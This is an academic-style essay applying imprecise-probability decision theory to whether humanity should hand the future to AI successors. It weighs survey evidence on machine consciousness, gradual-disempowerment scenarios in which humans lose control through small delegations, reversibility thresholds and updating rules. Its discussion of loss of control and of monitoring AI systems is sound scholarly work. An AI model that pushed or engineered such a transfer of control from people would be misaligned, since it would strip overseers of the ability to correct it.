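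For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Most were philosophers or other academics, AI researchers, forecasters, or specialists in digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will create one. Only eight of the 66 who answered put the chance of creation below 50%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important, so the survey is weak evidence about how many people deny these claims.

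Neither survey asked for the probability that matters for handover, which is the probability *a* that the successors would be unconscious. Someone who gives a 10% chance to digital minds being impossible in principle should put *a* at 0.1 or more, because in that case AI successors running on computers can't be conscious. She might put it much higher, because conscious machines could be possible, and even exist, while the systems that ended up in charge were unconscious. The question about whether anyone would create a digital mind is harder to use. Respondents who doubted it mentioned regulation and catastrophes that might come first, and those reasons are weak evidence about whether successors that have already taken over would be conscious.

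In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the theories themselves. Their model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as Global Workspace Theory, according to which a system is conscious if it broadcasts selected information to all its specialised parts. Others are looser, such as the view that something is probably conscious if talking to it is like talking to a person.

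The model starts with a one in six chance that any given system is conscious, then updates that figure using up to 206 indicators, ranging from whether the system is carbon-based to how well it solves visual puzzles. Sixteen experts judged how likely the language models of 2024 were to have the indicators, though only six completed the survey. Different indicators count as evidence under each stance, so each stance produces its own probability.

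For those language models, the median probability of consciousness ranged from 0.02, on stances based on biological similarity or electromagnetic fields, to 0.57, on a stance based on cognitive complexity. The combined figure was 0.08, compared with 0.85 for humans and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Source | Event | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers | AI never has subjective experience | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.50 (middle half) |
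| Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers | No AI has it by 2100 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.70 (middle half) |
| Caviola and Saad | Digital minds are impossible | 0.10 | |
| Caviola and Saad | Nobody ever creates one | 0.27 | |
| Shiller and colleagues | 2024 language models are not conscious | 0.92 | 0.43 to 0.98 (across stances) |

The high figure in the last row is consistent with the others because it concerns systems that already exist, and successors could be very different. Most of the AI researchers also doubted that the AI of 2024 was conscious, and their median estimate was 1%. Shiller and colleagues did not regard language models as the best candidates for consciousness even among AI systems, and they suggest that AI controlling a robot body might do better on some stances.

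They also warn against concluding that those models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the result depends so heavily on the starting figure of one in six. They chose that figure partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. The evidence as a whole is modest. It is about 0.43 times as likely if the models are conscious as if they aren't. Someone who started at one half would end up at about 0.30, and someone who started at 0.9 at about 0.80. The probability that the models are *not* conscious could therefore be 0.92, 0.70 or 0.20 on the same evidence.

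### Is denial a fringe view?

Serious doubt about machine consciousness is common. A quarter of the AI researchers put the chance that AI will never have experiences at 50% or more. Near-certainty is harder to measure, because the quartiles are consistent with anywhere from none to a quarter of them putting that chance at 95% or more.

Outright denial also has support in the science of consciousness. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, names two positions that rule out consciousness in neural networks running on ordinary silicon chips: Integrated Information Theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, and biological naturalism, which ties it to living things.

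Shiller and colleagues asked 13 experts to rate the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. Integrated Information Theory averaged only 1.9. The stance that treats similarity to living organisms as evidence of consciousness averaged 5.5, the third highest, and seven of the 13 experts gave it at least 7. That stance doesn't rule out machine consciousness, but it gave the language models one of their lowest scores.

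Denial is therefore a minority view with real support, and strong doubt is more common. A prior that puts *a* at 0.95 may be extreme, but nobody could exclude it as a view that only an eccentric would hold.

The ratings don't rank the theories reliably, though. The top five averages lie between 5.3 and 5.9, and individual ratings of the biological stance run from 0 to 9. With so few raters, replacing a few of them could have reversed the order.

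If each theory gets an equal vote, the kinds of theory that people have divided more finely get more weight. For example, the 13 stances include two versions of recurrent processing, which links consciousness to feedback loops. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that the theories fall into groups, depending on the level at which each one locates consciousness, and that this explains why language models score well on cognitive stances and badly on biological ones. If someone split every cognitive stance into three versions, language models would look more conscious on average, even with no new evidence about them.

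Counting people avoids that problem, but a bell curve doesn't fit their answers. The researchers' estimates of "never" have a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 33 points, so the middle 80% of a matching bell curve would run from −14% to 71%. It is better to build the sets from the answers themselves. The smallest set could be the median, 10%, and the medium one the middle half of the answers, from 1% to 50%. The widest could extend to 98%, the figure from the stances least favourable to the language models.

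Some people would reject the single estimate in the middle. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes the philosopher Tom McClelland's argument that we should be agnostic about artificial consciousness because current methods can't settle the question. Hill's model allows for this view because it doesn't require the sets to be centred on a single estimate. An agnostic's smallest set might run from 0.1 to 0.9, so she would have no confident opinion about handover even at the lowest stakes.

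The widest set may also be too narrow. The 13 stances leave out several existing theories, and the right theory may be one nobody has thought of yet. Shiller and colleagues considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but didn't, because they couldn't say how likely it was or what it would predict. That puts AI successors close to the bottom row of the decision tree. Surveys can show which opinions have more support, which is enough to order the inner sets, but they give little guidance about where the outermost set should end.

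### Conscious successors with worthless goals

So far this covers only half of what could make the future valueless, because conscious successors might still fill the universe with something pointless. VanRullen argues that consciousness and intelligence are separate properties, and that the danger an AI system poses depends mainly on its intelligence. Making a simple AI conscious would not make it more intelligent. Similarly, we could learn that the successors were conscious without learning whether their goals were good.

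The two could still be connected. VanRullen describes a suggestion that conscious AI would be kinder to people because empathy requires feelings of one's own. Sufficiently advanced intelligence might also require the same algorithms as consciousness, in which case successors capable of running the world would be conscious. Dreksler and colleagues found no consensus among AI researchers on whether conscious AI would behave more morally towards humanity. Of those researchers, 46% agreed that it would be more dangerous than AI without experiences, and 25% disagreed.

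Those answers are about the danger to people, not the worth of the successors' goals. Caviola and Saad came closer to measuring that worth by asking whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall. Their respondents leaned slightly towards positive but disagreed with one another. If that welfare were negative, the future could have negative value, and the worst outcome of handover would fall below 0.

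To combine the two uncertainties, let *b* be the probability that the successors have worthless goals *if they are conscious*. The future avoids being valueless only if they are conscious and their goals are worth something, so

*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

This doesn't assume that consciousness and goals are independent, because *b* already applies only to conscious successors. If consciousness makes AI kinder, *b* is lower.

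In the table below, the values of *a* come from the surveys and the 13 stances, and the values of *b* are invented. The table shows handover's lowest score in each set. Human control still scores 40.

| Level of confidence | Unconscious (*a*) | Worthless goals if conscious (*b*) | Valueless future (*p*) | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 72 |
| medium | 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.70 | 30 |
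| high | 0.01 to 0.98 | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.996 | 0.4 |

In the medium set, neither danger alone reaches the break-even probability of 0.6, but together they exceed it, so human control is the better option. The interval for *p* is 0.59 wide, while the two intervals it is calculated from are 0.49 and 0.30 wide. In the widest set, the interval for *p* can't be much wider than the interval for *a*, because *a* already goes up to 0.98.

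In the earlier example, the medium set ended at 0.4 and handover won. With the survey figures, handover wins at medium confidence only if people can also be confident that *b* is no more than 0.2. Even that condition may be too favorable to handover, since the survey's question about "never" probably understates *a*.

The upper figure of 0.70 combines the worst value of *a* with the worst value of *b*, and perhaps nobody believes both. Suppose one expert thinks the successors are as likely as not to be unconscious but would probably have good goals if they were conscious (*a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1). Another expects them to be conscious but worries about their goals (*a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4). The first expert's *p* is 0.55 and the second's is 0.46. Handover is the better choice under both priors and under every mixture of the two. Human control wins only if someone combines the first expert's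 *a* with the second's *b*, which gives a prior that neither expert holds.

A survey meant for this purpose should therefore ask the same people both questions. If it asked consciousness researchers about *a* and AI forecasters about *b*, each group would answer within its expertise, but the results wouldn't show which answers go together. Someone building the sets would then have to include every pair or use judgement to exclude some.

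### Birch's outer limit

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch asks how policy should treat animals, unresponsive patients and AI systems that might have feelings, given that experts disagree and may keep disagreeing for a long time. He proposes considering only views about consciousness that fall within a *zone of reasonable disagreement*. This zone includes positions that informed people can still defend in light of the evidence, and excludes those that are dogma or that the evidence has discredited.

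Birch says that if a credible theory in the zone implies that an animal can feel pain, policy makers should treat its pain as a realistic possibility and consider precautions. He doesn't ask them to pick the best theory. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge which precautions are proportionate, much as Hill wants experts to supply the ranking and others to decide how cautious to be.

Birch is worried about mistreating something that has feelings, but the danger in a handover is giving the future to something without them. Caution here means guarding against the possibility that AI successors aren't conscious. A credible theory on which machines can't be conscious would be enough to make a valueless future a realistic possibility. Such theories have scientific defenders and nobody has refuted them, so they seem to belong in the zone of reasonable disagreement.

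How far this limits the widest set depends on how the zone applies to priors. If a prior may give probability 1 to any single theory in the zone, *a* can be 1 and the zone sets no upper limit on it. A stricter rule would require every prior to spread its probability over several theories, in line with the advice in *From cacophony to hierarchy* against betting everything on one level of explanation. Suppose each prior had to give at least 0.1 to theories on which the successors would be conscious. Then *a* could be no higher than 0.9, but handover would score only 10 in the worst case, even if conscious successors were certain to have good goals. For handover to score 40, the minimum would have to be 0.4, and nothing in Birch's zone justifies a minimum that high.

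## Do the highest stakes bring the extreme prior back?

Hill's rule uses its widest sets of priors for the choices with the highest stakes, and an irreversible handover has about the highest stakes possible. The extreme prior therefore seems to return in the decision where it was a problem to begin with. If so, ranking the priors changes how people treat small bets, but they would decide about the handover just as they would under plain maxmin.

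Some of Hill's remarks support the objection. In a footnote about the precautionary principle, he says that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. In his model, every set in the ranking must also apply at some level of stakes, so nobody can exclude the far-fetched priors entirely by putting them in an outer set.

Handover need not reach that level, though. With $1 billion at stake, Ann used the widest set in her ranking, but Bob, who had the same ranking, used a narrower one. A society like Bob could use the medium set for handover and keep the widest for something worse than a valueless future. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* points out that even maxmin becomes fairly mild if the cautiousness function requires only moderate confidence over a wide range of stakes. But whether a society avoids the extreme prior this way depends on how cautious it is, not on how weak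 the case for *p* = 0.95 is. The prior's lack of support places it only in the widest set, and has no further effect once a society uses that set.

Choices between grave options also pose a problem. Suppose humanity has decided on handover and has to pick one of two designs for its successors. Engineers have tested the second design more thoroughly, but it takes longer to build, so its success is worth 90 instead of 100. In the medium set, *p* is at most 0.4 for the first design and 0.2 for the second, and their scores are 60 and 72. In the widest set, *p* can be 0.95 for either design, because the fringe prior makes it nearly certain that no machine feels anything. The scores are 5 and 4.5, so the less tested design wins.

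Both designs could lead to a valueless future, so they have the same stakes and Hill's rule assigns them the same set of priors. When options share a set, the rule is maxmin with a fixed set. If every choice about the long-run future has the highest stakes, the confidence ranking makes no difference to those choices.

### The verdict changes at 0.6

In a continuous ranking, handover loses once the upper edge of the set passes 0.6, long before it reaches 0.95. At 0.65, handover scores only 35. Adding the fringe then only increases the margin by which it loses.

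Excluding extreme priors would therefore help handover less than its supporters might hope. If everyone agreed to exclude all priors above 0.7, handover's score on the widest set would rise from 5 to 30, and human control would still win. The priors that matter most are just above 0.6, and people who hold them need not be extreme. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the successors are unconscious, and a 20% chance that their goals are worthless if they are conscious, puts *p* at exactly 0.6. If she became slightly more pessimistic about either question, she would oppose handover.

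How much the fringe matters depends on how much human control is worth. The break-even probability is 0.6 because human control is worth 40. If human control were worth 20, the break-even probability would be 0.8, and moderate pessimists could no longer block handover, but a prior of 0.95 still could. If it were worth only 4, the break-even probability would be 0.96, and even that prior could not block handover. The fringe therefore decides the matter by itself only when human control has poor but not hopeless prospects, and in that range wrongly refusing handover would lose a lot of value.

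### Would another measure of stakes help?

The verdict might depend on measuring stakes by an option's worst outcome, which is only one of the measures Hill allows. The table shows the stakes of full handover, a permanent transfer of a tenth of the future, and human control, which has a certain value of 40, under four measures.

| Measure of stakes | Full handover | Transfer of a tenth | Human control |
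|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome (lower means higher stakes) | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| Best outcome | 100 | 46 | 40 |
| Gap between best and worst | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Worst outcome of any option on the menu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full handover has the highest or joint-highest stakes on all four measures, so none of them gives a reason to judge it on a narrower set of priors. Human control scores 40 on any set, so the verdict on full handover stays the same.

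The menu measure does change the verdict on the smaller transfer. If full handover is also available, every option has top stakes, and the transfer scores 36.5 on the widest set and loses to human control. Without full handover, the stakes fall, and the transfer scores 42 on the medium set and wins. The choice between the other two options therefore depends on whether an option that everybody rejects is available. Choosing the smaller transfer doesn't expose people to the disaster that full handover risks, although a defender of the menu measure could say that any decision is grave when such an option is available.

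Hill wonders whether anyone who measured stakes by the best possible outcome would be pessimistic enough to use maxmin, which scores options by their worst prior. A more definite problem, which the gap measure shares, is that improving an option's best outcome can lower its score. Suppose two designs succeed in exactly the same circumstances and are worth nothing if they fail, but success is worth 60 with the first and 100 with the second. Nobody has any reason to prefer the first. But if a gap of 60 requires the medium set and a gap of 100 requires the widest, the first design scores 36 and the second scores 5. Hill's own measure can't produce this result, because improving an option's best outcome doesn't raise its stakes.

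Hill also mentions measures based on probability, such as the chance that an option's value falls below some threshold. That chance could be calculated from the largest or the smallest set in the ranking. In the largest set, the chance of a valueless future goes up to 0.95, so the fringe prior would raise handover's stakes. Those high stakes would then bring the fringe prior into the evaluation, where it would also lower handover's score.

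The smallest set is more promising. Its estimate is 0.2, and if research lowered it to 0.001, the stakes would fall too. This is principled, since a remote danger seems to call for less caution than a likely one. But people would be using the belief they are least sure of to decide how sure they need to be. If their best estimate was far too low, they would be less cautious when caution was needed.

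### When human control is risky too

Now suppose human control is worth 60 if humanity avoids catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, instead of a guaranteed 40. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe. When *q* is one third, human control is still worth 40 on average.

The next table uses the low and medium values of *p* based on the surveys, and its widest set again ends at 0.95. The values of *q* are invented. Both options now have a worst outcome of 0, so they have the same stakes and use the same set.

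| Level of confidence | Highest *p* | Highest *q* | Handover | Human control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.28 | 1/3 | 72 | 40 | handover |
| medium | 0.70 | 0.45 | 30 | 33 | human control |
| high | 0.95 | 0.98 | 5 | 1.2 | handover |

A bold society chooses handover and a fairly cautious one keeps control, but an extremely cautious one hands over the future permanently, because the worst prior about humans is slightly worse than the worst prior about machines. If the highest *q* were 0.91 instead of 0.98, human control would score 5.4 and win. The choice switches at about 0.917, so an irreversible decision depends on which of two poorly supported numbers is more extreme.

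Here the gap measure would reverse the verdict on full handover. The gap is 100 for handover and 60 for human control, so human control might qualify for the medium set, where it scores 33, while handover stays at 5. But this is a bad reason to keep control, since human control would get the narrower set only because it has less to offer. Making a good human future more valuable would lead people to give it up. If it were worth 100 instead of 60, the gaps would be equal, both options would use the widest set, and handover would win by 5 to 2.

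### Successors that suffer

A valueless future may not be the worst result of handover, because conscious successors could be miserable. Let *s* be the probability of a future full of suffering, and suppose it is worth −100. Handover's expected utility is then

100(1 − *p* − *s*) − 100*s* = 100(1 − *p* − 2*s*).

A sceptic about machine consciousness who puts *p* at 0.95 has only 0.05 left to divide between flourishing and suffering, so on her prior handover is worth between −5 and 5. On a prior with *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.6, where the successors are very likely to be conscious and quite likely to suffer, handover is worth −30. If both priors are in the widest set, the sceptic's no longer sets the minimum. Her view is now even reassuring, because unconscious successors can't suffer, and handover would be worth 0 even if she raised *p* to 1.

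The more pessimistic prior need not be extreme either. If suffering were worth −1,000, a 10% chance of it would reduce the expected value of handover to −10, even if the successors were otherwise certain to flourish.

At −30, handover scores below human control's 1.2, so the preferred option changes again. But the same argument applies to human control, because humans might also create suffering on that scale, for instance by running vast numbers of unhappy digital minds. Once both futures can have negative value, the choice depends on which has the less pessimistic worst prior about suffering.

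Admitting this outcome also answers part of the original objection, because a valueless future is no longer at the top of the scale. A cautiousness function could assign the widest set of priors only to options that risk suffering, so a design that could not suffer would have lower stakes. But the simplest way to guarantee that successors can't suffer is to make them unconscious, which would make the future valueless.

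### A hundred small steps

Splitting a large risk into small ones, as the bookmaker does, could also lead people to a full handover that they never chose. Suppose they transfer the future one hundredth at a time, and human control is again worth a certain 40. After one transfer, the total is 40.6 if the successors flourish and 39.6 if their share is valueless. The medium set, where *p* is at most 0.4, seems wide enough for such a small risk. On that set the transfer scores 40.2, above the 40 for keeping control, so people approve it. If they judge each of the other 99 transfers separately in the same way, they approve them all. The result is a full handover, which scores 5 on the widest set.

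The trick works because Hill's rule violates what *Stake-invariant belief* calls the package principle, the assumption that values add up across a set of bets. Someone with a fixed set of priors can't get into this position by splitting one bet into equal parts. If her set includes 0.95, she turns down the first hundredth, which scores 39.65, just as she turns down the whole bet.

At least Hill doesn't have to say that splitting a handover into small pieces changes anyone's beliefs. *Stakes and Beliefs* (Armendt 2009) explores the idea that how strongly someone believes something may depend on what they think is at stake. On that view, splitting the handover could make people surer that the successors would flourish, even though nothing about the successors had changed.

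The splitting problem has a plausible counterpart in the real world. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control through ordinary improvements in AI, without any system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need disappears. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also describes losing control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

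Nobody in these accounts chooses a handover. A company that lets AI run its purchasing compares its own costs and benefits, and the worst outcome it considers is a bad year. It could therefore follow Hill's rule perfectly while using a narrow set of priors, and so could every other company.

People might resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict over AI to make the path branch, reverse or jump. He cites the history of military technology, where inventions created options that people still had to decide to use. In reply to a similar objection, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce one another, since companies enriched by AI can use their money to shape the policies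 meant to restrain them. Jedlička's point is strongest for the early steps, because his examples come from times when governments and armies depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear.

### Judging the whole plan

The obvious reply to splitting is that people should judge the hundred steps together. Hill's rule can then tell them where to stop. Suppose the upper edge of the set rises evenly from 0.4 when nothing is at risk to 0.95 for full handover. If people transfer *k* hundredths of the future in total, the edge is 0.4 + 0.0055*k*, and the gain over human control is

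*k*(0.6 − 0.4 − 0.0055*k*) = 0.2*k* − 0.0055*k*².

This peaks at about 1.8 points at 18 steps and turns negative after 36. People who counted the total would hand over a little less than a fifth of the future and then stop. The risks don't average out over many steps, because all the steps depend on the same unknown facts about the successors.

Theorists of dynamic choice, which studies decisions that unfold over time, have long argued that people who depart from expected utility can't always rationally stick to such a plan. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) discusses this argument using the example of an investor in a new drug. She knows that the chance of regular results is one in three, but not how the rest divides between good and bad. Like most people in Ellsberg's experiments, she prefers known odds, so she would rather have a bet that pays $10 million on regular results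 than one that pays the same on good results. If both bets also pay $10 million on bad results, her preference switches, because "good or bad" has a known chance of two in three. Then she learns only that the results aren't bad. Both pairs of bets now offer the same choice, between $10 million on regular results and $10 million on good ones, so if she ignores the past she must reverse one of her earlier preferences.

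Hill replies that a plan covers only the situations a person expects to face. If the investor didn't expect to learn only that the results weren't bad, she had no plan for that situation, so she didn't break one. Hill proves that if she did expect it, consistency requires her set of priors to have a special form that doesn't produce the troublesome preferences.

For a handover, this means that a government that foresees all hundred steps should choose one plan for all of them, based on the stakes of the whole handover. If it doesn't foresee them, it isn't irrational, but it can still give away the future. Hill's reply also concerns people who receive new information, whereas splitting the handover into steps works even when nobody learns anything.

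A handover would involve many governments and companies, which makes it harder to be both consistent and cautious. Ellis (2018), in *On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games*, studies players who know their own type but not one another's, and who initially differ only in their tastes. If they all keep to their plans and ignore the past when they choose, they treat their uncertainty about one another's types as expected-utility maximisers would. In such a game, a player who wants to be cautious about the others' types has to give up either keeping to plans or ignoring the past.

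Another difficulty is deciding where a plan begins and ends. Thoma (2018), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, raises it against risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. If people view their many small gambles as one long series, the theory recommends roughly what ordinary expected utility does. If they may frame their choices more freely, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Thoma thinks this challenges alternatives to expected utility in general.

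In Hill's model, by contrast, a broad view risks excessive caution. The worst outcome of a long series of decisions is the sum of each decision's worst outcome, however unlikely it is that they all go wrong. If a government counts each purchase of an AI system as part of a possible handover, even the smallest purchase has the highest stakes. Counting each purchase separately leaves the government open to the splitting trick.

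Hill falls back on the argument that expected utility handles severe uncertainty so badly that this outweighs any advantage it has in choices over time. That may be a good reason to prefer his model as a general theory, but it is less reassuring here because handover involves both severe uncertainty and a long series of choices.

### Counting lost reversibility

A more practical reply is to look for the step that people can't reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating to it isn't enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance (2026)* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human skills by normal means.

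Suppose people can undo the first 59 transfers but not the sixtieth, which also makes the earlier ones permanent. Until then, the worst that can happen is a temporary loss, so the stakes are low and a narrow set is enough. At the sixtieth, the worst total drops from nearly 40 to 16. That step calls for a wide set, and with *p* at 0.95 it scores 19, far below the score for human control. The extreme prior can therefore block the sixtieth transfer, though it has no effect on the earlier ones.

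But this works only if people know where the threshold is. *Policy myopia* says it moves with the speed of AI progress and the depth of delegation. *The enrichment paradox (2026)* presents a model in which small improvements in AI can suddenly push society past a critical point, and risk assessments that assume steady change miss the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until humans have already ceded authority.

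This uncertainty creates a difficulty for Hill's measure of stakes, which counts the worst outcome however improbable it is. If there is any chance that the first transfer is the point of no return, that transfer has the stakes of an irreversible one. People would then use a very wide set of priors for every small delegation. A measure based on the probability of crossing the threshold would avoid this, but it would rely on someone's best estimate of where the threshold lies.

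Better monitoring would help with either measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Such figures would give governments the running total they need to judge the steps together. Many current efforts track other things. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)*, Meta concentrates on whether it can still understand and oversee its systems, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. These are properties of individual systems, and all of them could look fine while people delegated more and more to AI.

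People can also try to push the threshold further away. *The enrichment paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, similar to fire drills, and cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots fly manually more often. In its model, perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run.

### Perhaps the caution is right

A defender of Hill's model can accept that the extreme prior returns for full handover and deny that this is a fault. People who keep control can still hand over later if they find that the successors would flourish, but they can't undo a handover if they then find that the successors feel nothing. It seems reasonable to consider every prior, including the extreme one in the outermost set, before making an irreversible choice.

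On this view, the model's benefit lies in choices that are not final. Suppose people could let the successors run a remote region for ten years and then take it back. The total would be 42 if the region flourished and 39 if it didn't. Under plain maxmin, with the fringe prior of 0.95 in the set, the trial scores 39.15 and people turn it down, even though they could reverse it. Hill's rule can use the medium set, where the trial scores 40.8 and goes ahead. Hill compares beliefs to tools, noting that it would be foolish to use a wrecking ball on a bookcase even though it is right for a building.

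This defence seems right within limits, but it assumes that refusing handover is the cautious choice. Refusal is cautious when human control is safe and waiting does little harm. When human control might end in catastrophe, the widest set of priors can favour handover, as it did with *q* at 0.98, and the same rule then recommends the irreversible step. The calculation has to include the value of keeping the choice open explicitly, for instance by adding waiting as an option. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill 2015) develops a theory of such cases, in which people can put off a decision, at some loss, because they lack confidence in the relevant beliefs.

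People may overrate that option, however. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting brought no benefit and cost them money. This tendency disappeared when one alternative was clearly better. The same habit may explain some of the appeal of caution about handover.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if it could change the decision. *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty (2023)* describes someone who wants to be 90% sure before an important decision, is 60% sure, and stays at 60% however long she thinks about it. It recommends deciding once further thought has stopped changing the estimate. If nothing people could learn about machine consciousness would bring the edge of the widest set below 0.6, a society that insists on the widest set is refusing handover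 permanently rather than postponing it.

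## Can evidence remove an extreme prior?

A society that delays handover so that it can learn more needs a rule for changing its set of priors when evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard rule, which is to update each prior separately by Bayes' rule. This removes only the priors that assigned the evidence a probability of zero.

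Suppose people observe something that has a probability of 0.9 if the successors' future would be valuable and 0.1 if it would be valueless. A prior that started at *p* then moves to

0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)).

The table shows the result after one, two and three independent observations of this strength.

| Starting *p* | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.069 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
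| 0.95 | 0.679 | 0.190 | 0.025 |
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.925 | 0.578 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.932 |

One observation raises handover's score on the prior at 0.95 from 5 to 32, which is still below human control's score of 40. A second raises it to 81. Enough evidence of this kind can bring any single prior below the break-even probability of 0.6, unless it started at certainty.

But if the set contains every *p* between 0 and 1, some priors start high enough to stay near 1 after any number of observations. After three observations, the prior that started at 0.99993 is at 0.95, and those that started higher are higher still. The updated set still runs from 0 to 1, and even a million observations would not narrow it. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the standard updating rule doesn't allow learning without prior information,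 however strong the data.

### How far does inertia spread?

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder discusses a coin of unknown bias. Someone who rules out no opinion about the bias could see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and still have to treat every probability of heads on the next toss as open. The philosopher James Joyce accepts this. In his view, a person who really knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change her mind.

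Vallinder proves that excluding priors that start too close to 0 or 1 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every prior has to start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. One of them could start at 0.85 and be as firm as if it rested on 6,000 earlier tosses, 5,100 of them heads. Seeing 500 heads in 1,000 new tosses would lower it only to 0.8. For any run of tosses and any value in the permitted range, some very firm prior ends at that value. Excluding the most extreme priors about successors might therefore leave a narrower set that is just as immovable.

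Vallinder then argues that inertia affects nearly everything a person believes. Joyce wants a person's set to contain exactly the priors that are compatible with her evidence. Before she has any evidence, almost every prior qualifies. She should accept that if an event has an objective chance of 0.3, her probability for it should be 0.3, but this doesn't tell her what the chance is. She therefore starts out completely undecided about every claim that could be either true or false.

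She has trouble getting any further. She can't conclude from a coin's symmetry that it is fair unless she already trusts a theory of physics in which the time of day doesn't affect coin tosses, and she is undecided about physics too. She can't defer to experts either, because she is undecided about who they are. Vallinder concludes that she would stay completely undecided about any claim that her evidence didn't logically prove or refute.

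He is criticizing this strict view of evidence, not sets of priors in general. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of sets doesn't suffer from inertia, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes solving the problem by constraining the set as a whole. For handover, the danger is making the outermost set as wide as the evidence allows. People who do this can't expect research to change their minds, even though it may look like the most careful choice. A set that ends at 0.95 because expert opinion ends there can shrink, provided the evidence means the same thing under every prior in the set.

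### Discarding the worst predictors

Cattaneo points out in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* that the standard rule ignores how well each prior predicted the evidence. The *alpha-cut rule*, which he sets out in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), uses this information. It discards every prior that assigned the evidence less than a fixed fraction α of the highest probability any prior assigned it, then updates the rest by Bayes' rule.

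In the handover example, a prior at *p* gave the evidence a probability of 0.9 − 0.8*p*. If the set runs from 0.05 to 0.95, the prior at 0.05 predicted the evidence best, with a probability of 0.86. The prior at 0.95 gave it a probability of 0.14, which is about 0.16 times as high. A cut at α = 0.2 therefore removes the extreme prior at 0.95, but a cut at 0.1 keeps it.

Priors close to the extreme one may survive the cut. With α at 0.2, the remaining set ends at 0.91, and updating moves that end to 0.53. Handover then scores 47 and beats human control. With α at 0.1, updating moves the end from 0.95 to 0.68, and handover scores 32 and loses. The preferred option changes at an α of about 0.18, and the rule gives no reason to choose a value on one side of that threshold over the other.

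People can also use the rule to learn from complete ignorance. If they start with every *p* from 0 to 1 and use a cut at 0.2, one observation narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5. With a cut at 0.1, the same observation leaves the range unchanged, because its probability is 0.1 even under the prior that treats a valueless future as certain, and that is a ninth of its probability under the best prior, 0.9. With a cut at α, evidence removes that extreme prior only if it is more than 1/α times as likely when the future would be valuable as when it would be valueless.

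Cattaneo notes that when people update in several steps, the order of the data can affect the result. The number of steps matters too. Suppose two observations together have a probability of 0.81 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other. A cut at 0.1 then narrows the range of probabilities for the second hypothesis from 0–1 to 0–0.11, but applying the same cut after each observation removes nothing. A committee that reviewed one such observation every year would never learn anything, though it would learn a lot if it reviewed two together every two years. Cattaneo's remedy is to keep a running record of how well each prior has predicted.

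Vallinder objects to a similar threshold because it discards priors that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It does, but any rule that avoids inertia has to do something similar. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* defends such a rule and accepts a weaker standard of coherence in return.

### A contest between simulated gamblers

*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) compared updating rules by simulating gamblers who bet on coins whose probability of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In each game, the gamblers saw four new tosses and a random price, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. Each test lasted 1,000 games, and the gamblers remembered earlier tosses.

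One gambler was a standard Bayesian with a single prior that treated every bias as equally likely. Two others started with a wide set of priors, ranging from near-certainty of heads to near-certainty of tails. One used the standard rule and the other used an alpha cut with α at 0.75. Both gave a weight of three quarters to a bet's best expected payoff and one quarter to its worst, so they were much bolder than a maxmin gambler would be.

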